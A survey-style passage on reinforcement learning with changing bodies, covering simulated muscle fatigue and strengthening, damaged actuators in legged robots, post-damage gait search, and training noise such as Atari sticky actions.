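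LocoFormer may also adapt too slowly to sudden disturbances when the body is hard to control. According to the project page for *LocoFormer* (2025), this is partly because each robot's body stayed the same throughout a training episode. The policy had more practice identifying unfamiliar bodies than detecting changes in a familiar one. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, changed the settings during training episodes, on average every 250 steps.

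A policy can detect some settings only by taking a particular action, and training may teach it not to take that action. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions, which requires 405 environments when an episode lasts 100 steps. The first action gives half a point per step in every environment. The second gives between a quarter and half a point less in 404 of the environments, and half a point more in the last one. Trying the second action once loses at least a quarter of a point in almost every episode. Discovering the rare environment would gain at most 50 points in one episode out of 405, or about 0.12 points per episode on average. The policy with the best average reward therefore never tries the second action, and in the rare environment it gets half the reward it could.

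In other cases, the agent gets the evidence only after it has made the decision. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that must choose between several paths at the start, only one of which leads to any reward, and cannot turn back. With ten paths, even the best policy fails 90% of the time, and memory does not help because the agent has nothing to remember until it has chosen. Kumar and colleagues' robot faced a milder version of this problem on a hiking trail. Without a camera, it could not detect a step down until its foot was already dropping, and it fell or failed in 30% of its trials on the stairs. LocoFormer can use a fall to improve its next attempt if the robot still works afterwards.

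## Simulated fatigue: strength that falls with use

Because simulated fatigue depends on the agent's own exertion, a policy can learn to pace itself or rest. Most of the research concerns animated human characters, which can normally repeat a backflip indefinitely.

### The three-compartment model

Most of these simulations use a model that Xia and Frey Law published in 2008 for biomechanics. It treats a muscle as a pool of small units, each of which is resting, active or fatigued. Only active units produce force. Cheema, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Fatigued Movements for Virtual Character Animation*, write the changes in the three shares as

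$$\frac{dM_A}{dt}=C-F M_A \qquad \frac{dM_F}{dt}=F M_A-R M_F \qquad \frac{dM_R}{dt}=-C+R M_F$$

Here $M_A$, $M_F$ and $M_R$ are the active, fatigued and resting shares, which add up to 100%. $F$ is the rate at which active units tire, and $R$ is the rate at which fatigued units recover. $C$ is the rate at which resting units become active, and it depends on the load, the share of the muscle's maximum force that the movement needs. $C$ is positive when too few units are active, and negative when too many are active and the surplus returns to rest. Some versions also multiply $R$ by a constant $r$ during rest periods.

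Residual capacity is the strength that remains:

$$RC = 100\% - M_F$$

Suppose a muscle works at full effort and has no resting units left. Any unit that recovers goes straight back to work, so every unit is either active or fatigued and $M_A = 1 - M_F$. Starting from no fatigue, the fatigued share is then

$$M_F(t)=\frac{F}{F+R}\Big(1-e^{-(F+R)t}\Big)$$

With $F = 0.1$ and $R = 0.02$ per second, capacity falls quickly at first and then levels off.

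| Time at full effort | Residual capacity |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 62% |
| 10 seconds | 42% |
| 20 seconds | 24% |
| Indefinitely | 17% |

Capacity settles at $R/(F+R)$, where recovery balances fatigue. Cheema and colleagues state that a muscle with this ratio of $R$ to $F$ can hold 20% of its maximum indefinitely. That figure is $R/F$, which is close to $R/(F+R)$ only when $R$ is much smaller than $F$.

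Light work tires the muscle much less. If the same muscle holds a load of 10% of its maximum strength, its fatigued share levels off at about 50%, which leaves five times the strength it needs. Recovery is slow. After 20 seconds at full effort, the muscle needs about 35 seconds of rest to halve its fatigued share.

### A humanoid that learns to rest

Filming acrobats until they are exhausted is expensive and risks injuring them, so Cheema and colleagues wanted tired movement to emerge without recordings of it. They trained a simulated humanoid with 28 controllable joint movements on running, hopping, cartwheels, backflips and a spinning martial-arts kick.

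The humanoid first learned each skill at full strength by imitating a recorded clip. A second network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish the humanoid's movements from the clip, and the humanoid received a higher reward when the discriminator failed. The program also recorded the largest torque, or turning force, that each joint used. The policy's input included a fatigue level, but at this stage it was a random number that changed at every step, so the policy learned to ignore it.

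For the second stage, the program gave each joint movement its own three-compartment model and capped the torque $\tau$ at the share that fatigue had left:

$$|\tau| \le RC\cdot\tau_{\max}$$

The largest knee torque across the five skills was about 810 newton-metres, so at a residual capacity of 25% the simulator limits knee torque to about 200. Running needs at most 421, so the knee has to lose almost half its capacity before the cap affects running.

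Each episode in this stage started at a random level of fatigue. It lasted 33 seconds instead of 10, so that fatigue had time to build up. The rates were $F = 1$ and $R = 0.01$. By the formula above, a joint at full effort would drop to about 6% of its strength in three seconds, far faster than in any real athlete.

When Cheema and colleagues shrank the torque limits of a humanoid from the first stage, it fell over because it had never practised with less strength. The retrained humanoid did three cartwheels, stood or took a few steps from about the 6th to the 19th second, and then did a fourth. Nobody had shown it how to rest, but resting presumably helped because it let the humanoid do another convincing cartwheel later, whereas carrying on would have ended in a fall. Its kicks also became lower, its hops shorter and its running slower, and it tucked its body in more during backflips.

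The policy also controls the stiffness of the whole body, which lets the humanoid relax. Without this control, its shoulders jittered when it was supposed to be resting.

Training used only one pair of rates, but the policy also worked with others, such as $F = 3$ and $R = 0.02$ for cartwheels. A single setting takes the humanoid through many levels of strength, and the policy observes the current fatigue, so it needs less information about how fast the humanoid is tiring. An animator can therefore make the same character fitter or less fit by moving a slider. According to Cheema and colleagues, this works only if training includes both a fairly fast loss of strength and some recovery.

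Cheema and colleagues show in a video that hiding the fatigue level from the policy made its movements worse, but they give no score for the effect. The result is plausible because the policy can't tell a tired knee from a fresh one by its angle alone.

The main numerical comparison measures how far the humanoid's joint angles are from those in the nearest frame of the recording. For backflips, this distance was 0.18 for an ordinary imitation policy and 0.44 for the fatigued one. For cartwheels, it barely changed, from 0.24 to 0.25. Fatigue clearly changed the backflips, but the distance doesn't show whether they looked convincingly tired or just clumsy.

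### Why a fatigue penalty failed

Designers can also penalize fatigue in the reward instead of reducing the character's strength. *Predicting Mid-Air Interaction Movements and Fatigue Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheema et al., 2020) did this with a simulated arm trained to point at targets. Its reward included a term for the difference between the load and the active share of the muscle. In the later work, Cheema and colleagues added the same term to the humanoid's imitation reward and removed the fatigue limits on its torque.

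The humanoid wrongly kicked low while it still had plenty of capacity and higher as its calculated capacity ran out, because by then most of the reward came from imitation. It also jumped higher than the person in the recording. Cheema and colleagues think it was exploiting the extra time in the air to "rest" its muscles.

A hypothetical example shows how this could benefit the agent. Suppose a kick takes 10 steps of hard pushing and 20 steps in the air, and only the pushing is penalized. A third of the steps are then penalized. A higher kick with 12 steps of pushing and 30 in the air reduces that share to 29%, although each kick takes more effort.

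Reversing the term didn't help. The humanoid imitated the clip at first and then moved faster, which used even more energy. Several other reward settings had the same problem.

A penalty subtracts reward for effort but leaves the humanoid's strength unchanged, so the policy will still exert itself whenever the imitation reward it gains is larger than the penalty. If the fatigue model calculates that a leg has 20% of its strength left, a humanoid with a penalty can still use 100%. A hard limit makes the missing torque unavailable, so the policy has to find a movement that works without it.

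The published comparison shows only the spinning kick, and the penalty came from a pointing task that had no imitation reward to compete with. A penalty designed for acrobatics might work better, although Cheema and colleagues found that this approach needs careful tuning.

### Characters that cannot stop

A policy can rest only if its task leaves time for it. In *Tired Actor*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to imitate more than 11,000 recorded human motions. They scaled its torque limits by its remaining capacity and added a small fatigue term to the reward. They also randomised the fatigue and recovery rates between episodes, a form of domain randomisation over levels of fitness.

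The character rarely paused to recover, and when it was too tired to keep up, it kept moving until it fell. It had to match each recording frame by frame, and Zhang and colleagues ended an attempt when its joints were on average more than half a metre out of place. A character that pauses while the recorded runner keeps going will soon be that far behind.

The policy trained with fatigue did learn smaller ways to save effort. Across 500 walking recordings, its steps averaged 0.385 metres, compared with 0.407 for a version trained without fatigue. That version lacked both the torque limits and the fatigue term, so either could have caused the difference. Zhang and colleagues also gave a variant of the policy distant targets instead of a recording to follow. This variant took smoother paths around corners than the version without fatigue, though on very sharp turns this meant arriving later.

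Feng, Xu and Liu (2023) had a similar problem with resting in *MuscleVAE*, although they used a far more detailed body. Their character has 284 simulated muscles, each with three compartments. It learned from about 25 minutes of recorded walking, running and jumping. To make training efficient, they trained a network to approximate the simulator and used it to improve the policy.

The character often kept moving until it lost its balance, because the training objective rewarded it for reproducing the recordings however tired it was. But when Feng and colleagues made it stop running and stand or walk for a few seconds, its muscles recovered and it went back to its original running style. Standing restored more strength than walking. For this test, they made the muscles tire 50 times faster than usual to show the effect quickly.

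As with the acrobatic humanoid, the policy still worked when Feng and colleagues changed the fatigue and recovery rates after training. With both rates multiplied by 5, 10 or 25, the character could still move around, though its style changed sooner.

### Strength to spare

The effect of fatigue on performance depends on the character's initial strength. Zhang and colleagues set each joint's limit to the highest torque that joint needed in any of the recordings. Most motions use less than a tenth of that, so a character can lose 80% of its strength and still walk normally. If training had spread the starting levels of fatigue evenly, most episodes would have been too easy to teach the policy how to move when fatigued.

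They therefore started a growing share of episodes close to exhaustion. Under their formula, the median starting capacity fell from about 69% early in training to 23% later. The table shows how often the finished policy could follow 140 recordings it had not trained on.

| Strength left at the start | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97.9% |
| 50% | 97.1% |
| 20% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 94.3% |
| 5% | 89.3% |

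Changing the fatigue rates had a larger effect. Raising $F$ from 2 to 10 reduced the success rate to 76.5%, and also raising $R$ from 0.05 to 0.2 brought it back up to 93.2%. The success rates follow the same order as the capacity left under sustained full effort, which may explain the differences. According to the formula, that capacity settles at about 2.4% with the original rates, 0.5% with faster fatigue, and 2.0% when recovery is also faster.

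Training with fatigue didn't reduce the success rate on ordinary motion. The policy trained with fatigue succeeded on 97.9% of the 140 recordings and the one trained without it on 96.4%, a difference of only two recordings. The advantage was also small on 7,200 recordings of people reaching for things, a kind of motion absent from training, at 71.4% against 70.2%. Training with fatigue made the policy slightly less accurate on the training recordings, raising the average position error from 34.7 to 37.4 millimetres.

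Zhang and colleagues don't report how the version trained without fatigue performs when its strength is reduced, so their results don't show how much of the policy's robustness to weakness came from training with fatigue and how much came from its generous torque limits.

Uneven fatigue could be harder to handle than general weakness. In one demonstration, a character whose legs started 99% fatigued fell over with the rest of its body fresh, but another whose whole body was 99% fatigued kept its balance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in strength between joints. In another, a character running in a circle drifted off course when the inner half of its body was tired. Tiring the outer half mainly made its movements smaller.

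### Appearance and human data

These studies of whole-body characters judge fatigue mostly by how it looks. They compare pictures, videos and curves of simulated effort, but don't compare the tired movements with recordings of tired people. *Tired Actor* does use human recordings for its success rates, but those rates measure how well the character follows a motion, not whether it tires like a person.

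According to Cheema and colleagues, researchers have validated the three-compartment model mainly on tasks in which people hold a steady load, which are much simpler than a cartwheel. Real joints also tire at different rates, but Cheema and colleagues use the same rates throughout their humanoid's body. *Fatigue-PINN* (2025) describes a version of the model with a separate fatigue profile for each joint.

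Feng and colleagues demonstrate fatigue under a steady load. Their character held its arms out horizontally, and over two minutes the arms sank. After a minute's rest, the character could raise them to their original height. A feedback controller held the pose and the researchers had fixed the body in place, so the realistic-looking result demonstrates the muscle model rather than a learned strategy.

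The simulated arm in the 2020 pointing study predicted people's ratings of their own exertion with good accuracy, according to *Simulating Interaction Movements via Model Predictive Control* (Klar, Fischer and colleagues, 2022). The 2020 study didn't check whether the arm followed human paths or bent its joints as people do. The agreement therefore supports using the arm to estimate how tiring an interface will be, but it is little evidence that the arm's movements are realistic.

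More recent work also uses simulation to study fatigue in people. *Towards Real-World Identification of Fatigued Muscle Groups via Musculoskeletal Simulation* (2026) uses a simulated arm with 63 muscles to work out which muscle group is tired. The arm comes from MyoSuite, a set of simulated bodies and tasks.

### Stimulating real muscles

Fatigue is a practical problem for people who use functional electrical stimulation, which makes a muscle contract by passing a current through the skin. The muscle responds less as it tires, and no sensor directly measures how much strength it has left.

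In *I am Robot*, Wannawas, Shafti and Faisal (2021) trained policies to control this stimulation in simulated arms and legs. For the simplest task, raising and lowering a forearm, the system observed only the elbow's angle and speed. A recurrent network learned to predict the next movement from earlier movements and stimulation. The policy used the network's memory, a set of 20 numbers, in place of a fatigue reading. When the memory had fewer than ten numbers, the policy didn't learn to deal with fatigue.

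Each episode represented three minutes, with a new target every five seconds. Muscles started up to 30% fatigued, then tired further at random rates. At full stimulation, they would reach 50% fatigue in one to two minutes.

The forearm policy had a low average error after about 10 episodes, but its errors went one way in the first half of each episode and the other way in the second. It had apparently learned a compromise that was too strong for fresh muscles and too weak for tired ones. It could cope with fatigue after about 25 episodes, or 75 minutes of simulated practice. For cycling, which involved six muscles, the policy learned the task after about 30 episodes and could cope with fatigue after about 60.

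Wannawas and colleagues compared the learned policies with a standard feedback controller, which reacts to the current error and to the error that has built up over time. As the muscles tired, the limb moved more slowly than the controller was tuned for, so error accumulated and the controller overshot the target by more and more. The policies' overshoot varied less. Average errors were similar, but the policies' were slightly lower on cycling and horizontal arm movement.

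The forearm policy was then tested on one human volunteer after 30 episodes of simulated training. Both the policy and the feedback controller did worse than in simulation. The policy was steadier than the feedback controller, which became unstable in places, but the feedback controller had a slightly lower average error on one of the two tasks. With only one participant, the test shows that transfer to a real arm is possible, but not that it is reliable.

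These policies had no opportunity to rest the muscle, because the targets kept changing and the reward depended only on accuracy. They could make up for weakness by stimulating the muscle harder, which also tires it faster. That may be the right choice for someone who needs to lift a cup now, but a policy trained this way doesn't learn to save strength for later.

### Muscles that strengthen with exercise

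Living muscle can also become stronger with use, so in robots built from muscle tissue, an action that once produced the right movement can become too forceful. *Hitting the Gym* (Schaffer, Pamu and Webster-Wood, 2024) simulated a flexible, worm-like robot with 42 muscles and trained policies to make its tip reach one of eight targets.

A muscle's maximum force $\lambda$ stays fixed within an episode. Before the next episode $i$, the program raises it according to how much the muscle has just worked:

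$$\lambda_i=\min\Big(\lambda_{i-1}\big(1+\beta|\epsilon_{i-1}|+\gamma|f_{i-1}|\big),\ 2\lambda_0\Big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the strain on the muscle, $f$ is the force it produced, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are small constants. The maximum can't exceed twice its starting value, $\lambda_0$. With the published constants, a muscle working at full force in every episode would double its strength after roughly 6,200 of the 8,500 training episodes. Muscles that stop exerting force keep the strength they have gained.

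Schaffer and colleagues trained 80 policies, half with strengthening muscles and half with muscles of constant strength. The policies with strengthening muscles learned faster and reached higher maximum rewards for all eight targets, although Schaffer's team had expected the changing muscles to slow learning. The gap was largest for the distant targets. The researchers suggest that gradual strengthening acts as a makeshift curriculum, because strong contractions can make the simulation unstable and it helps to learn coordination while the muscles are still weak.

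Greater strength alone could also explain much of the result, especially for distant targets, because the comparison muscles stayed at their initial strength while the others could become twice as strong. A third group with double-strength muscles from the start would separate the effect of gradual strengthening from the effect of being strong.

The policies also had no incentive to exercise idle muscles that might be useful later, because strength increased only between episodes and each policy maximised the reward within the current one. Muscles grew because they were useful for reaching the target.

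## Damage and impairment: weak motors and lost limbs

A burnt-out motor doesn't recover with rest as a tired muscle does, so a damaged robot has to find a way of moving that relies less on the broken part. Most research on this uses four-legged robots with twelve motors. Each leg has one motor that swings it sideways at the hip, one that swings the thigh and one that bends the knee.

### How a simulator breaks a joint

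The simplest way to simulate a weak motor is to multiply its torque $\tau$ by a coefficient $k$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tau' = k\,\tau$$

*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula. A motor with $k = 0.1$ produces a tenth of the commanded torque, and one with $k = 0$ produces none, leaving its joint limp.

*Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) lowers the motor's maximum torque instead. Suppose a motor can produce 20 newton-metres, a step needs 4, and the damage leaves the motor with 25% of its strength. If the simulator lowers the maximum to 5, the step is unaffected. If it multiplies the requested torque by 0.25, the leg gets 1 newton-metre instead of 4, unless the policy compensates by requesting 16. "A motor at 25% strength" can therefore mean a mild fault or a serious one, depending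 on how the simulator applies the damage.

In a third version, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, multiply the policy's action by a health value $h$. On their four-legged robot, the action is an offset from a standard pose $q_0$, so the joint's target becomes

$$q^* = q_0 + s\,h\,a$$

where $a$ is the action and $s$ a fixed scale. With $h = 0$ the target is simply the standard pose, and nothing in the formula weakens the motor that holds the joint there. Zhang and colleagues call such a joint fully disabled, but it behaves more like a stuck joint than a limp one.

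To simulate a locked joint, Zhong and colleagues restrict its commanded angle $q$ to a narrow band around a fixed position $c$:

$$q' = \text{clip}(q,\ c-0.05,\ c+0.05)$$

The angles are in radians, so the joint can move about 3 degrees either way. *Saving the Limping* (2022) describes a similar method that overwrites the joint's limits in the simulator.

Masking replaces a signal with zero. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion with Impaired Joints Using Random Joint Masking*, Kim, Shin and Kim (2024) zero both the torque of a randomly chosen joint and the policy's action for it. Designers can also mask a sensor reading, which leaves the joint working but hides its position from the policy.

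On real robots, researchers usually imitate damage in software because altering the hardware can be dangerous. *Saving the Limping* describes a "softlock" that can freeze any joint at any moment. Li and colleagues restricted their robot's joints by making the motors push back hard when a joint moved outside a permitted range. Neither method reproduces the grinding or intermittent contact of a failing motor.

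### A worked case: a walking robot with an arm

Zhong and colleagues mounted an arm on a Unitree Go2, a small commercial four-legged robot. The robot tilts its body to extend the arm's reach, which shifts weight onto particular legs. If it leans towards an object at its front right while its front-right leg is weak, it may fall.

In training, 95% of episodes include a fault, which weakens all three joints of one leg. The program draws $k$ for each joint between 0 and 0.25. Even sampling would rarely produce an almost dead motor, since only 4% of draws would fall below 0.01. The program therefore shifts a growing share of the draws towards zero:

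$$\rho(t) = 0.3\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{t}{5000},\,1\right)$$

Here $t$ counts training iterations. The share $\rho$ is 15% after 2,500 iterations and stays at 30% from iteration 5,000 on. Training lasts 80,000 iterations, so the easy early phase is short.

Two further networks handle the fault:

- The fault estimator receives the last tenth of a second of leg movement and gives each of the twelve leg joints a probability of being faulty. For the first 3,000 iterations the walking policy receives the true fault labels instead, because the estimator's early guesses would mislead it.
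- The posture module takes the tilt that the arm's policy requests and adjusts it to the estimated fault. In one reaching test with a weak front-left knee, it reduced that leg's share of the robot's weight from 30% to 20%.

The researchers tested the simulated robot with one faulty joint at a time while it walked and then reached for targets. The table shows how often it avoided falling, averaged over six joints. The baseline is Robo-Duet, a similar controller with no mechanism for handling faults.

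| Fault in the test | Baseline | No fault estimator | No posture module | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% strength | 38% | 68% | 90% | 92% |
| No strength | 29% | 53% | 70% | 81% |
| Locked joint | 56% | 76% | 87% | 91% |

Knee faults were the hardest to handle. With the full method, the robot survived 67% of trials with a dead front-left knee, compared with 88% with a dead front-left hip. The posture module added about 10 points when the joint had no strength, but made little difference when the joint was only weakened.

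The real robot had to pick an object off the ground and place it on a table, with 20 trials for each combination of fault and table height. With a partly weakened joint and a 50 cm table, it never fell and placed the object 19 times. With a locked joint and a 90 cm table, it stayed upright in 14 trials and placed the object in 9. Zhong and colleagues explain that the posture module limits the steep upward tilt that a high table requires, so the robot prioritizes staying upright over completing the task. They did not test the baseline or a healthy robot on this task, so the trials show that the policy transfers to hardware but not how much the fault training contributed.

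### Limping, hopping and dragging

Heavy robots are less able to recover with quick corrective steps. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot, in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*. Their policy chooses how fast to step as well as where to move each joint. In each training episode, one random joint weakens at a random moment.

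The faults become more severe as the policy improves. Each joint, when impaired, starts at 25% strength. Each time the robot follows its speed commands well enough with that joint impaired, and doesn't fall, the program lowers the joint's impaired strength by 1.25 percentage points, so it reaches total failure after 20 successes. Zhong and colleagues' schedule, by contrast, advances regardless of how well the policy performs.

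After a knee failure, the simulated Kyon often switched to walking on three legs. After a hip failure, it kept using the damaged leg for balance, since the other two joints still worked. On three legs, it stepped faster while one foot was on the ground and slower while two were. A comparison policy with no control over step frequency also switched to three legs, but with less regular footfalls and jerkier movements. That policy also trained with a different reward for foot timing, which may explain part of the difference.

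A robot that loses two legs has to move differently. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, trained a Go2 robot for four conditions: healthy, one front leg failed, one hind leg failed, and both hind legs failed. Each condition has its own small network, called an expert, and a fault detector selects which one controls the robot. With both hind legs disabled, the robot uses its front legs to drag its body along.

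These behaviours depend partly on how the designers adjust the reward. A reward for a tidy trot penalises a limp, even when limping is the best the robot can do. Turrisi and colleagues therefore stop penalising contact between the trunk and the ground when two legs have failed. Kim and colleagues drop three rewards for normal gait in faulty episodes, and Gravina and colleagues ignore the timing of damaged legs. Zhong and colleagues go further and reward the robot for moving the healthy foot opposite the damaged leg towards the body's midline, so the robot did not discover that shift in support unaided.

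The table summarises the other five studies.

| Study | Faults in training | Faults in tests | Compared with | Main result | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One joint disabled | One joint disabled | An earlier walking policy | Walked where the earlier policy failed | Yes, indoors and outdoors |
| Turrisi and colleagues | One leg or both hind legs | The same | One network for all conditions | Higher reward under every fault | Yes, a demonstration |
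| Gravina and colleagues | One joint loses power mid-episode | The same | Versions with less help in inferring faults | Closest to a policy told the fault | Yes, on flat ground |
| Zhang and colleagues | Random sets of weak joints | Up to 8 weak joints | Policies trained without faults, or without health estimates | Higher scores on all 11 tasks | No |
| You and colleagues | Two weak or dead joints, 44 pairs | 22 other pairs | The same networks trained healthy | Higher return and fewer falls | No |

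### The cost to healthy walking

Training with faults can make a healthy robot walk considerably worse. The best evidence comes from You and colleagues, who trained each of several networks twice, once on a healthy simulated robot and once with faults, then tested every policy with and without faults. The robot was healthy in about 30% of the fault-training episodes. The table shows two of the networks. One is a plain network that processes all the robot's readings together. The other mirrors the robot's body, with separate units for joints, legs and trunk that exchange information.

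| Return | Healthy robot | Two damaged joints |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, healthy training | 33.9 | 16.9 |
| Plain network, fault training | 24.9 | 20.0 |
| Body-shaped network, healthy training | 32.6 | 15.6 |
| Body-shaped network, fault training | 27.2 | 22.4 |

Fault training lowers performance on an undamaged robot by 27% for the plain network and 17% for the body-shaped one. It improves average return only if the robot is damaged more than about 75% of the time with the plain network, or about 44% with the body-shaped one, and few owners would keep using a robot that was damaged that often.

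The results for falls are different. Healthy robots never fell under any of these policies, so fault training did not increase their falls. On damaged robots, it reduced falls from 31% to 12% of episodes with the plain network, and from 40% to 6% with the body-shaped one. That reduction could easily justify slower walking for a robot on another planet.

After fault training, healthy robots earned lower returns and controlled their speed less accurately. The plain network's average error in following speed commands was about six times as large. This is probably because these policies receive almost no history, only the current readings and the previous action, so they move cautiously whether or not the robot is damaged. A policy that detects faults might avoid much of this loss in performance.

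None of the studies that use fault detectors properly tests whether training with faults worsens walking on a healthy robot. Turrisi and colleagues found that their separate experts performed as well as a single network on a healthy robot, but that network had also trained with faults. Their result therefore shows only that using separate experts does not harm healthy walking. Zhong and colleagues trained their policy on a healthy robot in only 5% of episodes, but all their tests involve a fault.

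### Faults that training left out

Zhong and colleagues trained their robot on weakened joints, but it survived almost as many trials with locked joints (91%) as with joints at 10% strength (92%). They write in the main text that they trained it exclusively on weakened joints, but in an appendix they write "primarily", so locked joints may not have been entirely new to it.

A locked joint was also an easier fault. The baseline survived 56% of trials with a locked joint but only 38% with a joint at 10% strength, perhaps because a stiff leg can still carry weight. The full method's training carried over to locked joints, but its gain over the baseline was therefore smaller, at 35 points compared with 54 for joints at 10% strength and 51 for dead joints.

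You and colleagues tested a milder kind of novelty. Their 22 test pairs were new combinations, but the joints in them had probably all failed in training as part of other pairs. The fault-trained policies beat the healthy-trained ones on these pairs, so what they learned wasn't limited to the combinations they trained on. There are no scores for the 44 training pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance dropped on new combinations.

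A controller that selects from a list of faults has no expert for a fault outside that list. If a Go2 with Turrisi and colleagues' controller lost both front legs, the detector would have to choose one of its four conditions, and the selected expert would have been trained for a different condition. Designers can add more experts, but each one learns only from episodes with its own fault. Turrisi and colleagues already ran more than 16,000 simulated robots at once to provide about 4,000 for each condition.

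### Inferring the fault from movement

A robot can work out which joint has failed without being told, because a broken joint's movement soon stops matching its commands. In a test where the fault changed every second, Zhong and colleagues' estimator identified the correct joint after about 0.05 seconds, or two or three control steps. Gravina and colleagues varied the length of the observation history and found that adding a single earlier observation, 0.02 seconds old, gave most of the improvement, while longer histories added little.

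As in *RMA*, though, the estimator learns from true values that only the simulator can supply. These values wouldn't be available when training on a real robot with unknown damage.

Simply adding faults to training may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested three policies with damaged joints. One was trained without faults and another with faults. The third was also trained with faults, but it received an estimate of each joint's health based on the last ten steps.

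| Task (simulated) | No faults in training | Faults in training | Faults and health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 on flat ground, return | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie (two legs) on flat ground, return | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Robot arm stacking cubes, success | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

The middle policy seems to have lacked the ten-step history as well as the estimates, so memory alone might explain the gap. Zhong and colleagues' experiment is more informative because the walking policy still received 0.6 seconds of history without the fault estimator. Even so, removing the estimator reduced survival at 10% strength from 92% to 68%. The policy had the evidence it needed but apparently didn't learn to use it as well without explicit training.

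The estimate also has to identify the damaged joint. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the separate health values with one number for the whole robot, performance fell to 82% of the full method's. A measure of overall strength doesn't help the policy much if it doesn't show which leg is weak. Even with separate values, the method did no better than the policy trained without faults in about 16% of the damage conditions tested on Cassie.

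### Searching for a new gait after the damage

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues trained a robot with six legs and 18 motors only in its intact state. Before the robot was damaged, a program searched in simulation for the fastest way to walk in each of many styles. The styles differed in how much of the time each leg touched the ground, with five levels per leg, which allows 15,625 combinations. After 40 million simulated trials over about two weeks, the program had a map of roughly 13,000 gaits and their speeds.

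When damage slows the robot down, it searches the map:

1. Pick a gait that has a high predicted speed or an uncertain one.
2. Try it for a few seconds and measure the real speed.
3. Correct the predictions for that gait and for similar ones.
4. Stop if the measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait. Otherwise repeat.

The third step is what makes the search fast. The corrected prediction for a gait $x$ is

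$$\mu(x) = P(x) + \mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}(\mathbf{m}-\mathbf{p})$$

Here $P(x)$ is the gait's speed in simulation, $\mathbf{m}$ lists the measured speeds of the gaits tried so far, and $\mathbf{p}$ lists their simulated speeds. The vector $\mathbf{k}$ holds the similarity of $x$ to each gait tried, and the matrix $\mathbf{K}$ holds the similarities among those gaits, plus a term for measurement noise.

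With only one trial and negligible noise, the correction is the similarity times the error. Suppose a gait is predicted to reach 0.30 m/s but reaches only 0.05 m/s because it relies on a missing leg. For a gait with a similarity of 0.8 to the one tested, the predicted speed drops from 0.28 to 0.08 m/s. For one with a similarity of 0.1, it drops from 0.26 to about 0.24 m/s, so that gait becomes the better candidate. A single failed trial can therefore rule out many gaits that depend on the same leg.

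Cully and colleagues tested this on the real robot, with 40 runs per condition. The table compares the median speed after the search with that of a standard hand-designed gait that doesn't adapt.

| Condition | Standard gait | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
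| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

For the four kinds of damage, the search typically took 8 trials and 66 seconds. The robot needed a camera to measure its own speed, but it didn't need a diagnosis of the damage. Without the map, the same kind of search over the 36 numbers that define a gait found no working controller.

The main advantage of searching is that nobody has to list the possible faults in advance. The map only has to contain a gait that still works, and at least one of its 13,000 gaits probably barely uses the missing leg. Policies trained on faults can respond within a few control steps, but they are reliable only for damage similar to what the designers simulated. LocoFormer, which learns across several falls, is somewhere between the two.

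Searching for a gait also works only if the robot survives the failed trials. A light six-legged robot can try a bad gait and merely stall. A 68 kg robot that loses a knee motor on a staircase can't experiment for a minute, because it has to respond correctly on the next step.

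## When noise during training helps and when it hurts

Random noise often leaves the best behaviour unchanged, whereas a robot with a dead motor needs a new way to walk. Training with noise can still help, because it rules out strategies that work only when every episode is identical. But noise can also make it harder for an agent to learn which actions are good. In some games, agents trained without noise did better in noisy tests than agents trained with it.

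### Sticky actions

Atari video games are a standard test for reinforcement learning, and on the usual emulator they are deterministic. The same joystick moves from the same start always produce the same game, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, proposed a perturbation called sticky actions to prevent this. At each step, the emulator may repeat the last action it executed instead of the agent's choice $a_t$:

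$$\tilde a_t=\begin{cases}a_t & \text{with probability } 0.75\\ \tilde a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.25\end{cases}$$

A memorised sequence that switches actions 20 times works as planned only if every switch happens on time, which has a probability of $0.75^{20}$, or about 1 in 300. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for a late move. Machado and colleagues found that sticky actions greatly reduced the scores of the Brute, a program that searches for a good fixed sequence and replays it, but did less harm to agents that react to what they see.

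The noise helps here because determinism is an artifact of the emulator, like the exact ninety-degree turns in Jakobi and colleagues' noiseless simulator. The noise doesn't make the game easier, and it may well lower an agent's score.

### Practising indoors for an outdoor match

A tennis player might prepare for a windy outdoor match by practising indoors, where the basic strokes are easier to master. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, report something similar in reinforcement learning. They wrote simplified versions of three Atari games on grids small enough for a program to list every possible state and the probability of every move between states. The 60 variants (33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout) differed in layout, noise level and how the ghosts or opposing paddle moved.

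Their noise changes the dynamics. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that a given action takes the game from state $i$ to state $j$, and let $|S|$ be the number of states. The noisy probability is

$$p'_{ij}=\frac{|S|\,p_{ij}+\delta_{ij}}{|S|+\sum_j \delta_{ij}}$$

Before each game, the program draws each $\delta_{ij}$ at random from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 (low noise) or 0.5 (high noise). The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

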